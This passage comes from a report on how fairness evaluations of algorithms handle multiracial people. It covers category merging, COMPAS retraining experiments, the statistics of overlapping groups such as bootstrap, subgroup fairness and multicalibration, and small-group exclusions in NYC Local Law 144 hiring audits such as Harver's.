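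In another experiment, the researchers kept people recorded as "Other" as a separate group, reassigned each of them to the race of the person with the most similar data, or left them out of training. In every case, they measured how accurate the predictions were for the "Other" group. Keeping a separate group often worked best for predicting employment. For predicting income, no option was always best, and reassignment gave more accurate predictions than a separate group with two of the algorithms. Two of the five fairness algorithms could not make predictions for people from a group that was left out of training.

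These results provide little evidence about multiracial people specifically, because most people in the "Other" category in the 2000 census were Hispanic. The experiment also measured accuracy within one group, and the most accurate option for that group may not leave the smallest gap with other groups.

Whoever is in "Other", merging groups in training can improve predictions for a small group, and a developer can test whether it does. Merging them in evaluation cannot improve predictions, and it removes the figures needed for that test. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky therefore recommend choosing training categories through experiments and knowledge of the setting, but evaluating on the most detailed groups available. They also advise extreme caution about reassigning people to other categories, even in training, because an automatic method could put people in groups they do not belong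 to.

They make a partial exception for methods that adjust a model's outputs after training. These methods typically learn only one or two numbers per group, such as the score a person needs to be selected, so small groups pose less of a risk and more detailed categories are more likely to help.

A further experiment suggests how a developer could decide whether to pool multiracial people with their component groups in training. The researchers tested models on Black women, who share a race with Black men and a gender with White women. They trained the models on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. When the models predicted income, the choice of training group made little difference, with AUCs of 75 to 77 percent. When they predicted travel time, a model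 trained on Black women scored 67 percent and one trained on White men scored 59 percent. Even the best mixture of Black men and White women did not work as well as training data that included Black women.

The same test would work for Black–White applicants. If a model trained on people who are only Black or only White predicts their outcomes as well as a model whose training data includes Black–White people, pooling loses little. If it predicts them worse, the developer needs more data on Black–White people. However, Black women are an intersection of race and gender, so a developer cannot tell from the results for them which result to expect for Black–White applicants.

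### Retraining on the COMPAS data

*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) studied how the composition of broad racial groups affects a model trained on them. A "non-White" group, for example, may contain only Hispanic people or people from several other groups as well. Mickel used the data behind the COMPAS controversy to train simple models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The models did not receive race as an input. They differed only in which defendants they were trained on, and Mickel tested them all on the same racial groups.

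The table shows the false positive rate, which here is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model expected to.

| Groups in the training data | Black | White | Hispanic | Other | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39.7% | 15.2% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 67.8% |
| Black and White | 41.0% | 15.6% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 67.9% |
| White, Hispanic and Other | 35.1% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 68.0% |
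| White and Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 67.7% |
| Black, Hispanic and Other | 41.3% | 16.5% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 67.4% |
| Black and Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 67.4% |

Overall accuracy stayed within 0.6 points across the six models, but the false positive rate for Black defendants varied by almost 7 points. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed that variation.

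The models that wrongly flagged the fewest Black defendants were trained on data that included none. This is probably because Black defendants had the highest recorded reoffending rate in this dataset, so a model trained without them predicts reoffending less often for everyone. It wrongly flags fewer people but also misses more who do reoffend, which is why accuracy barely changed. The overall true positive rate fell from 62.9 percent for the model trained on everyone to 57.9 percent for the one trained on White and Hispanic defendants.

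Some of the other changes rest on very few people. The percentages that Mickel reports for "Other" are consistent with a test group of 69 defendants, of whom 28 reoffended. The group's accuracy ranged from 62.3 to 65.2 percent, a difference of two people, and its true positive rate ranged from 35.7 to 50.0 percent, a difference of four. The Hispanic figures are consistent with a group of 102, whose accuracy varied by three people. The results for Black defendants are more reliable because that group is several times larger.

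In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025), all six models had a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero for Asian and Native American defendants. No realistic model predicts reoffending perfectly, so these figures show only that the test contained a handful of these defendants. The two groups make up less than 1 percent of the data, and the paper merges them into "Other" for its main analysis.

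The dataset has no multiracial label either. Mickel points out that multiracial defendants may be recorded as "Other" or under one of their races, and nothing in the data shows which. The experiment supports the claim that the make-up of a broad category can matter even when average accuracy does not change, but it cannot show how a model treats multiracial defendants.

### Correcting a gap between two groups

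Lee and colleagues used the same data to ask what happens when a developer tries to remove a disparity with categories that are too broad. They trained models to minimise the sum of two quantities:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

The unfairness term measures how strongly the predictions depend on the group labels, and λ sets its weight. When λ is zero, the model is optimised only for accuracy.

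When the researchers supplied only two ethnic labels, Caucasian and non-Caucasian, the penalty reduced the gap between those two groups in average predicted risk of reoffending. Gaps among the more detailed ethnic groups remained, as did the gap between men and women. The penalty depends only on the labels it receives, so a model can satisfy it by lowering the average for non-Caucasian people as a whole while Black and Hispanic defendants still have very different predictions. A penalty that used the detailed groups and gender brought all these averages closer together.

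In the full analysis, which also corrected for age, the improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 66.3 percent to 64.6 or 63.2 percent, depending on the version of the penalty. Some disparities persisted among the youngest and oldest people, probably because the training data had only about 5,000 defendants and many subgroups were small.

The mathematics in Lee and colleagues' study also applies to multiracial people, although the study did not test them. If an algorithm selects the same share of every combination group, such as Black, White and Black–White applicants, selection rates will also be equal under folding, a single mixed category or counting in every group, because an average of equal rates is the same rate. But equal rates after folding can hide a large gap between Black and Black–White applicants.

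The guarantee applies only to rates that an algorithm has made equal. Giving a model detailed labels does not ensure that it will equalise the rates for new people, particularly in groups with few training examples. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the Asian and Pacific Islander experiment. Broader labels can still be more effective in training, provided that developers check the results on detailed groups.

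### A model that failed only for "Other"

A study of surgical patients shows how hard it can be to interpret a disparity in a residual group. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) reviews research by Lucas and colleagues, who used data on 112,077 patients to predict hospital readmission within 30 days of colorectal cancer surgery. They compared four types of model and applied the four-fifths rule in both directions, so a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 counted as a failure.

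The models passed the test for Black patients compared with White patients. They failed only for patients recorded as "Other", who made up less than 6 percent of patients. If the researchers had dropped that group, as many studies do, the models would have passed.

The meaning of the failure is less clear. Lucas and colleagues noted that "Other" may include patients whose race the hospital had misclassified or whom staff had labelled without asking. Multiracial patients could be among them, but the study did not measure how many there were or how the models performed for them. The "Other" group also had the lowest false positive rate, so it did not fare worse on every measure. All four models' error rates differed significantly across racial groups, including groups that passed the four-fifths rule. Ahmed treats the findings as a sign of possible inequity, not as proof of harm.

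### When regrouping changes an error rate

A model that estimates everyone's risk correctly can still have different error rates for different groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this happens whenever the groups differ in certain ways, such as when poverty has left more people in one group at high risk of illness. If a group's error rate changes once multiracial people are counted in it, the reason may therefore be that the mix of risks within the group has changed.

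Suppose a hospital's model correctly sorts patients into those with a 90 percent chance of readmission and those with a 30 percent chance, and flags the high-risk patients for extra care.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Expected readmissions | Flagged among them | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black only | 20 | 80 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| Black–White | 50 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
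| Both groups together | 70 | 130 | 102 | 63 | 62% |

Counting the Black–White patients as Black raises the Black group's true positive rate from 43 to 62 percent. But the model estimates risk equally well for both groups and makes the same decision for any two patients with the same risk. An auditor who saw only the true positive rates could conclude that the model works poorly for Black patients under one rule for categorising Black–White patients and much better under another.

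Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons that control for such differences, for instance by weighting the patients so that the groups have the same mix of risks. In the example, the gap between Black and Black–White patients would then disappear. A gap that remained after weighting would be stronger evidence that the model works worse for one group. But the comparison also depends on the recorded outcomes, which unequal access to care can distort, as it did in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

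## Computing fairness when people belong to several groups

If an evaluation counts people in every group they belong to, a Black–White applicant is in both the Black group and the White group. Each group's selection rate is still easy to compute, because it depends only on that group's members. Comparing the two groups is harder, because most statistical formulas assume that the groups share no members.

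### How shared members change the gap

Suppose 800 applicants marked only White, 800 marked only Black and 200 marked both. The algorithm selects 60 percent of the White-only applicants, 40 percent of the Black-only applicants and 50 percent of those who marked both. The gap between the two single-race groups is 20 percentage points. If the applicants who marked both are counted in each group, each group has 1,000 members. The selection rates are then 58 percent for White applicants and 42 percent for Black applicants, and the gap falls to 16 points.

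To see why, let a be the fraction of each group that belongs to both, s the selection rate of these shared members, and p_W and p_B the rates for people who marked only White or only Black:

White rate = (1 − a) × p_W + a × s

Black rate = (1 − a) × p_B + a × s

Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared term:

gap = (1 − a) × (p_W − p_B)

Here a is 0.2, so the gap is 0.8 × 20, or 16 points. Because the gap does not depend on the rate s, it would be 16 points whether the algorithm selected all 200 Black–White applicants or none of them. It therefore does not measure how the algorithm treated them.

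The impact ratio does depend on s, but the overlap can only leave it unchanged or move it closer to 1. This can change whether an algorithm passes the four-fifths rule. If the algorithm selects 50 percent of White-only applicants and 39 percent of Black-only applicants, the ratio is 0.78, which fails. If it also selects 50 percent of Black–White applicants, counting them in both groups raises the ratio to 0.82, which passes.

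When the two groups differ in size, people who belong to both make up a larger fraction of the smaller group, so their selection rate affects the gap. In the earlier example with 8,000 applicants, the Black–White applicants' low selection rate lowered the Black rate much more than the White rate, so counting people in every group they belong to widened the gap from 9 to 10.7 points.

Real populations can be even more lopsided. OMB's *The Bridge Report*, a study of how to compare new multiple-race data with older single-race data, simulated a population with eight times as many multiracial people as its survey had found. Counting people in every group they belonged to, rather than only in one main race, made the American Indian and Alaska Native population more than five times as large, while the White population grew by only 16 percent.

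Using people who marked only White as a fixed reference group also avoids the overlap. In the example with 1,800 applicants, the gap between that group and everyone who marked Black is 18 points.

### Why a bootstrap must resample people

Rates for overlapping groups are not statistically independent. If the algorithm happens to select a few more Black–White applicants than usual, both rates rise together. The variance of the gap is therefore:

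Var(gap) = Var(White rate) + Var(Black rate) − 2 × Cov(White rate, Black rate)

Standard formulas leave out the covariance because it is zero when groups share no members. In the example with 1,800 applicants, leaving it out gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the gap, when the correct figure is about 2.0. If half of each group were shared, the standard error would be about 40 percent too large, and an evaluator might dismiss a real disparity as chance.

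A bootstrap can account for the covariance automatically. The evaluator draws 1,800 people at random, with replacement, from the 1,800 in the data, so some appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the gap, repeat this a few thousand times and measure how much the results vary.

In each draw, the evaluator must take a person's whole record, including every race they reported. Resampling the Black and White groups separately can put a Black–White applicant in one sample but not the other. Copying each multiracial applicant into two rows and then resampling the 2,000 rows has the same effect. Both shortcuts remove the covariance and bring back the inflated standard error.

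Testing many overlapping groups also means that some gaps will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It still limits false alarms when groups overlap, but it can be stricter than necessary because the tests partly repeat one another. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that overlapping subgroups need more care but leaves them aside, assuming "counterfactually" that each person belongs to exactly one group.

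### Subgroup fairness and the weight of small groups

Equal rates for two overlapping groups can hide extreme treatment of the people who belong to both. For example, an algorithm might select half of the White-only applicants, half of the Black-only applicants and no Black–White applicants. If Black–White applicants make up a fifth of both the White group and the Black group, each group has a selection rate of 40 percent and the impact ratio is 1.00.

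Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, described the same problem for race and gender. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women. It accepts half of all men, women, Black people and White people, but no Black women at all. They proposed checking a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For each group g, an auditor multiplies two quantities:

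(share of the population in g) × |overall selection rate − selection rate of g| ≤ γ

An algorithm is fair by this definition if the product is within the limit γ for every group in the collection. The table applies the formula to the earlier example with 8,000 applicants, where the overall selection rate was 48.75 percent.

| Group | Share of applicants | Gap from overall rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
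| White only | 75% | 1.25 points | 0.0094 |
| Black only | 12.5% | 7.75 points | 0.0097 |
| Asian only | 6.25% | 1.25 points | 0.0008 |
| Black and White | 2.5% | 18.75 points | 0.0047 |
| Asian and White | 3.75% | 11.25 points | 0.0042 |
| Everyone who marked Black | 15% | 9.6 points | 0.0144 |

By this measure, the 1.25-point gap for White-only applicants counts twice as much as the 18.75-point gap for Black–White applicants. With γ at 0.01, the rate for White-only applicants may differ from the overall rate by up to 1.3 points, and the rate for Black–White applicants by up to 40. All five combination groups pass. The algorithm fails only if the auditor also checks everyone who marked Black, so checking this overlapping group adds some protection here.

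Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this weighting gives minorities less protection. They imagine an algorithm that gives a favourable outcome to 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. The formula gives an unfairness of 0.063 if the minority is a tenth of the population and 0.007 if it is a hundredth, although each group's rate of favourable outcomes is the same in both cases.

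Kearns and colleagues weight disparities by group size for statistical reasons. A small group's rate is uncertain, and without some restriction on the groups, an auditor could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it misclassified. This uncertainty is worth reporting, but it doesn't justify discounting a clear disparity. The standard error for the 200 Black–White applicants is about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain their gap of nearly 19 points.

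Foulds and colleagues' alternative, differential fairness, does not weight groups by size. It compares the probability of each outcome between every pair of combination groups and requires the ratio to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. A smaller ε means fairer outcomes, and a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22. In the hiring example, the largest ratio is between Asian–White applicants, at 60 percent, and Black–White applicants, at 30 percent, which gives an ε of 0.69. The drawback is that a very small group with an extreme rate can determine the result, as the single multiracial applicant did in the first hiring example.

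The basic measure in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* is the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups, including intersections. Applied to race, it would compare everyone who marked Black, everyone who marked White and everyone who marked both. But rare intersections made the estimates unstable, so the paper's reported results use a weighted version.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the worst-treated group can be computationally infeasible when many attributes define the groups. An audit for race alone avoids this problem because a computer can check every group. Seven yes-or-no columns, one for each minimum category in the 2024 federal standard, define at most 2,187 groups, since a group's definition can require yes, require no or accept either in each column.

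### Training a model with overlapping groups

The overlap also matters to a developer who wants to correct a disparity. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, developed methods for training a classifier while limiting how far each group's rate can differ from the overall rate. The methods work for any groups that the protected attributes define, including overlapping ones. With enough data, the trained classifier approaches the most accurate one that meets the limits. This guarantee is weak when the smallest group has few members.

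Yang and colleagues proved that the one-way guarantee described earlier, that fairness across combination groups ensures fairness across the broader groups built from them, holds for many fairness measures besides selection rates. They also showed that the most accurate fair classifier may need a different decision rule for each combination, even if the developer sets limits only for the broader, overlapping groups. A developer who wants equal rates for the Black and White groups may therefore need a separate rule for Black–White applicants.

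*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* criticises Kearns and colleagues and Yang and colleagues for weighting groups by their frequency, though the criticism applies to only one of Yang and colleagues' two experiments. Both of those experiments used protected attributes with two values each, so they did not test the method on people with several races. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) gives people of multiple races as a reason to allow groups to overlap, but it concerns choosing a varied subset of data, where one Black–White person can help to meet the quotas for both groups.

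Multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to be calibrated for every group in a chosen collection. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 30 percent of the members it gives a 30 percent risk turn out to have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a model α-multicalibrated if, within each group, the average true probability among people who receive the same prediction is within α of that prediction, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group.

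The groups may overlap, but the guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose a hospital model predicts a 30 percent risk of readmission for 800 patients who marked only Black, 800 who marked only White and 200 who marked both. If the true risk is 27.5 percent for the single-race patients and 40 percent for the Black–White patients, the average is 30 percent in both the Black and White groups, each of which includes the patients who marked both. The model is calibrated for both groups at this prediction, but it understates the risk for every Black–White patient. To detect the error, the developer has to add Black–White patients to the collection as their own group.

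Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm can learn such a model only for groups above a minimum size, and it needs more examples as that minimum gets smaller. Multicalibration also does not equalise selection or error rates. The readmission model in the earlier example was calibrated for both Black-only and Black–White patients, but its true positive rates for the two groups were very different.

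Of these methods, multicalibration has the best-documented commercial use. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses their version in hundreds of models. Developers supply features instead of a list of groups, and the algorithm searches for combinations of features where the predictions are wrong. Given a yes-or-no column for each race, it could find a Black–White group without anyone naming it.

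Their error measure divides each group's miscalibration by its expected random variation, so a smaller group must have a larger error to get the same score. If two groups are equally miscalibrated but one has a hundredth as many people, its score is about a tenth as high. Weighting by population share would make it a hundredth as high.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration produced better multicalibration on some tasks than a specialised method that sets aside data for a separate correction. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model. As with subgroup fairness, this extra computation matters mainly for very large collections of groups.

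### What half a member means

All these methods treat membership as yes or no. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) allows overlapping groups but states that its approach works only when each person's membership is well defined. Fractional assignment, also called "fuzzy" membership, gives a person a weight between 0 and 1 in each group. In the example with 1,800 applicants, dividing each multiracial applicant equally between their groups gives each group a total weight of 900. The gap is then 17.8 points, compared with 20 for single-race applicants alone and 16 when multiracial applicants count fully in every group they belong to.

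A weight of one half could mean that the person had an even chance of choosing Black on a form that allowed only one race. In *The Bridge Report*, OMB considered using such fractions to continue statistics collected before 2000. It tested equal fractions and fractions based on a health survey that asked multiracial people for their main race. In data from Washington State, the survey-based fractions came closest to the old racial distribution, while equal fractions overstated the American Indian and Alaska Native share.

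The weight could also mean that someone is half Black by ancestry or identity, but marking two boxes doesn't show either. A person with one Black grandparent and a person with a Black parent may both mark Black and White, and either may identify fully with both groups. Assigning them fractions also recalls the "quadroon" category of the 1890 census.

The more practical objection for a fairness evaluation is that fractional weights split a single act of discrimination between groups. If an employer rejects a Black–White applicant for being Black, the applicant bears the full harm, but the Black group's figures include only half a rejection. Fractional weights therefore suit comparisons with old single-race statistics better than tests for discrimination.

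NCES's *Managing an Identity Crisis* (2008), a guide for US education agencies, points out that equal fractions are also inaccurate if people would not have split evenly between their groups. OMB warns that the variance calculated from fractional assignment is too low. The calculation treats the fractions as known, although nobody knows which race each person would have chosen.

When software estimates race from a name or address, a weight of 0.8 for Black represents the evaluator's uncertainty about an unrecorded answer. If an applicant has marked both Black and White, the weights don't represent that uncertainty, because the answer is recorded.

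### One column for each race

The simplest way to store several races is to give each person one row and each race its own yes-or-no column:

| Applicant | Black | White | Asian | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To count people in every group they belong to, the evaluator computes, for each column, the selection rate among the rows with a 1. Here the rate is one of two for Black applicants and two of two for White applicants. The pattern across the columns identifies the combination group, so the same table works for both rules. A row of zeros needs a separate code to show whether the person declined to answer or belongs to a group that the form did not list.

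Machine-learning code often creates similar columns but requires each row to add up to 1, as in the definition that Lee and colleagues use. The evaluator has to drop this requirement because Applicant 3's row breaks it. New Zealand's recommended format, described in *Effects of Ethnic Classification on Substantive Findings in Adolescent Mental Health Outcomes*, has no such requirement. The format uses six overlapping columns, one for each broad ethnic group.

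Even when a dataset records each race a person reports, researchers can lose that detail by merging the variables. *Pain Care Disparities and the Use of Virtual Care*, a study of US veterans, built a yes-or-no variable for each race and then merged them into one, which put everyone in more than one group under "multiple races reported". Keeping the original variables alongside the merged one would have allowed multiracial people to be assigned to groups in other ways.

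In releases up to 2024, Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, accepted several columns but computed results for each combination of their values. To count people in every group they marked, an evaluator had to analyse the three race columns one at a time. AI Fairness 360 required a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group and returned an error if they shared members, so it could not directly compare everyone who marked Black with everyone who marked White.

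Later releases may behave differently, but the three-row table is enough to test any version. A tool that counts each person in every group they belong to will report two Black applicants and two White ones. A tool that forms combination groups will report one Black, one White and one Black–White applicant. If the results include only two applicants, the tool has dropped the multiracial one.

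## Groups judged too small to report

Evaluators who use combination groups soon end up with very small groups, and many leave out those groups' results. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools allow this. They require a category for multiracial applicants but let auditors omit its impact ratio if the category makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In one 2025 audit, this exception applied to 2,440 multiracial applicants, who had the lowest selection rate of any racial group.

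### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The law takes its racial categories from the workforce report that employers file with the federal government. One category is for Hispanic people of any race. The other six are for people who are not Hispanic: White, Black, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and "Two or More Races". The last category groups all non-Hispanic multiracial people together, so it can hide differences between, say, Black–White and Asian–White applicants.

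An implementing rule, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate. If it only scores them, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of the category that scores above the median for all applicants. In both cases, the auditor then calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of the two sexes, the seven racial categories and the 14 combinations of sex and race. Multiracial applicants appear as a racial category and again as multiracial men and multiracial women.

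Under the rule, an auditor "may exclude" a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data from the ratios. If so, the summary must give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their rate. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirmed in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the exclusion is optional and that the required calculations are a minimum. An auditor could therefore report the ratio for a small category, or add separate results for Black–White applicants. The law does not require employers to act on a poor result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

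### Enforcement in late 2026

The law remains in force, but the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

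The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that conducts these audits, report this in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City*, published by the law firm WilmerHale in November 2026, described a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. It advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But stricter enforcement would not restore the missing ratios, because leaving them out is legal. At most, the department could demand better justifications.

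### The Harver audit

Harver sells online games that measure job applicants' behavioural traits and compare them with a model for a particular role. Employers receive a recommendation for each applicant. In July 2025, the auditing firm BABL AI published its audit of the platform under Local Law 144, based on tests Harver had run on applicants from 2024. An applicant counted as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile for the role.

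The table gives the published figures for each racial category. The last column divides each rate by the Black rate, the highest, to fill in the ratios the audit omitted.

| Category | Applicants | Share | Selection rate | Published ratio | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,908 | 10.8% | 0.590 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 398 | 0.3% | 0.585 | N/A | 0.99 |
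| White | 63,086 | 40.1% | 0.571 | 0.967 | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 15,030 | 9.6% | 0.542 | 0.918 | 0.92 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 378 | 0.2% | 0.542 | N/A | 0.92 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 37.5% | 0.539 | 0.914 | 0.91 |
| Two or more races | 2,440 | 1.6% | 0.527 | N/A | 0.89 |

The multiracial ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths rule. But pymetrics' customer summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*, sorts ratios into three bands and labels the one from 0.8 to 0.9 as evidence of bias that employers should monitor. The multiracial category would have been the only racial category in that band. Because its ratio was marked "N/A", the band was empty, and the summary describes the assessments as fair.

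The audit gives the group's size as the reason for the omission, so the next step is to check how uncertain the rate is. For a group of n people with selection rate p, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 2,440 people and a rate of 0.527, the margin is 2.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 50.7 to 54.7 percent. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between multiracial and Black applicants, which is 6.3 points with a margin of 2.1, or the gap between multiracial and White applicants, which is 4.4 points with a margin of 2.0. The gap with Asian applicants is 1.2 points, smaller than its margin of 2.0, so the data do not show that the tool treats multiracial applicants worse than Asian ones. The interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.86 to 0.93. The whole interval is above 0.8 but it includes 0.9, so it is less certain that the ratio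 falls in the warning band than that it passes the four-fifths rule.

The 2,440 people are all the applicants recorded as multiracial in 2024, not a sample, so 52.7 percent is exact for that year and needs no margin of error. But employers usually read an audit to learn how the tool is likely to treat similar applicants next year, and the margin matters for that purpose.

The tool selected 50.6 percent of the 1,273 multiracial men, the lowest rate of all 14 combinations of sex and race. The benchmark in that table was the rate for Black men, 58.1 percent, so the ratio for multiracial men was 0.87. This ratio, too, was reported as "N/A".

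BABL AI's criteria called for an uncertainty analysis and tests of statistical significance, and the firm passed Harver on both. The published summary omits both sets of results, which would have shown that the multiracial group was large enough for a useful estimate.

Missing race data adds a much larger uncertainty to every row of the table. The audit had no race for 317,513 applicants, twice as many as it could classify. If 1.6 percent of them were also multiracial, that would add about 4,900 people. The multiracial selection rate would be 17 percent if the tool had selected none of these 4,900 and 84 percent if it had selected all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 2-point margin assumes that applicants who gave their race resemble those who did not.

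In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made similar calculations for the 116 audits under the law they had found by November 2024. When they assumed that everyone with missing data could belong to the group in question, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they divided the people with missing data among the groups in proportion to the people with known data, the figure fell to 28 percent.

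### A small share of the data can be a large group

The margin of error for a group's results depends on the number of people in the group, but the 2 percent rule is based on the group's share of the data. The same share can be very different numbers of people in datasets of different sizes.

| Data | Applicants of known race | Smallest group whose ratio the auditor must report |
|---|---|---|
| The city's example of a scoring tool | 168 | 4 |
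| Harver, 2025 | 157,198 | 3,144 |
| Eightfold, 2025 | 16.2 million applications | About 325,000 |

The first row comes from an example in the rule, which reports ratios for groups of four people because four is 2.4 percent of 168. The rule therefore requires a ratio for a group of four but not for Harver's 2,440 multiracial applicants. In the example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, so they tied for the highest rate, 75 percent, and have a ratio of 1.00. If one more of them had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The Wilson interval, which is suited to very small groups, gives a range of 30 to 95 percent for their underlying rate.

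Auditors do not have to use the exception. Another example in the rule includes a ratio for 41 Native American applicants, who make up 1.6 percent of the data, the same share as Harver's multiracial applicants. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a tool made by the company Eightfold, reports ratios for Native American applications, which make up 0.8 percent of the data, and Pacific Islander applications, which make up 0.3 percent. In that audit, multiracial applicants had the highest scoring rate of any racial category, 0.672, so the Harver result does not mean that hiring tools in general disadvantage them.

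Even if Harver pooled ten similar years of data, an auditor could still omit the ratio for multiracial applicants. The pool would include about 24,400 of them, enough for a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but they would still make up 1.6 percent of all applicants.

The auditing company Eticas wants the city to abolish the rule. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that it lets auditors leave out the groups the law is meant to protect, which may also be the most vulnerable to algorithmic bias. They cite 2020 census figures for New York City, where non-Hispanic multiracial women make up 1.83 percent of the population, multiracial men 1.57 percent, American Indian and Alaska Native people about 0.2 percent, and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders about 0.04 percent.

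The criticism is strong for the two Indigenous categories. If an employer's applicants matched the city's population, an auditor could omit these groups' ratios from every audit, however many people applied. The criticism is only partly right for multiracial people, who make up about 3.4 percent of the population. At that share, the race table would have to include their ratio, and only the table that combines race with sex could omit it. Applicants do not always match the population, however, and the multiracial share in the Harver audit was less than half the city's. Eticas also overstates the effect when it writes that the law "systematically excludes" these groups, because the law permits the omission but does not require it, and the groups' counts and rates remain public.

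Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often omitted the ratios for the two Indigenous categories. They also cite an earlier analysis of 13 audit reports in which a fifth of the ratios were missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### The case for leaving small groups out

If the city abolished the rule, auditors would have to publish ratios that mean very little. Suppose a tool selects half of a large White group, and an auditor applies the four-fifths rule to a small multiracial group. The next table shows how often random variation alone would produce the wrong result. In the middle column, the tool gives multiracial applicants the same 50 percent chance as White applicants. In the last column, it gives them a 35 percent chance, so the true ratio is 0.70.

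| Multiracial applicants | A fair tool fails | An unfair tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 40% |
| 50 | 6% | 27% |
| 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 2,440 | Almost never | Almost never |

With 20 applicants, the test wrongly flags about one fair tool in eight as unfair. It misses an even larger share of unfair tools, so a reassuring ratio for a small group is no more reliable than an alarming one. An audit with 23 ratios also has many chances to produce a false alarm.

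As in the first hiring example, a small group with the highest selection rate can also distort every other group's ratio. In the Harver audit, the tool selected 64.5 percent of 138 Native American or Alaska Native women, the highest rate for any combination of sex and race. The margin of error is 8 points, and the difference from the rate for Black men could easily be due to chance. If the auditor had used these women as the benchmark, the ratio for multiracial men would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tool would have failed the four-fifths rule.

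An auditor can sensibly leave a very small group out of the benchmark and still report that group's own ratio. Auditors already disagree about which groups can be the benchmark. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group.

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold results. If only one Pacific Islander woman applies to a company and the audit reports a selection rate of zero for her group, anyone who knows she applied can tell that the tool rejected her. Statistical agencies often withhold figures for groups below a fixed size to prevent this. They may also need to withhold a second group's figures, because a reader could otherwise work out the first group's figures by subtracting the published ones from the total.

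The 2 percent rule requires auditors to publish the count and rate of each category they exclude, so it does not protect privacy. Anyone can easily calculate the missing ratio from those figures. The omission mainly affects readers who look only at the ratios, and they may include the people who most need a warning.

### Intervals and minimum counts

The simplest remedy is to publish a margin of error with every rate and ratio. Readers can then see that an estimate for 2,440 people is fairly precise and one for four people is nearly worthless, and the auditor doesn't have to decide which groups are large enough to report. The formula given earlier works well for large groups, but the Wilson interval is more reliable for small groups and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If 10 of 20 applicants are selected, the Wilson interval runs from about 30 to 70 percent.

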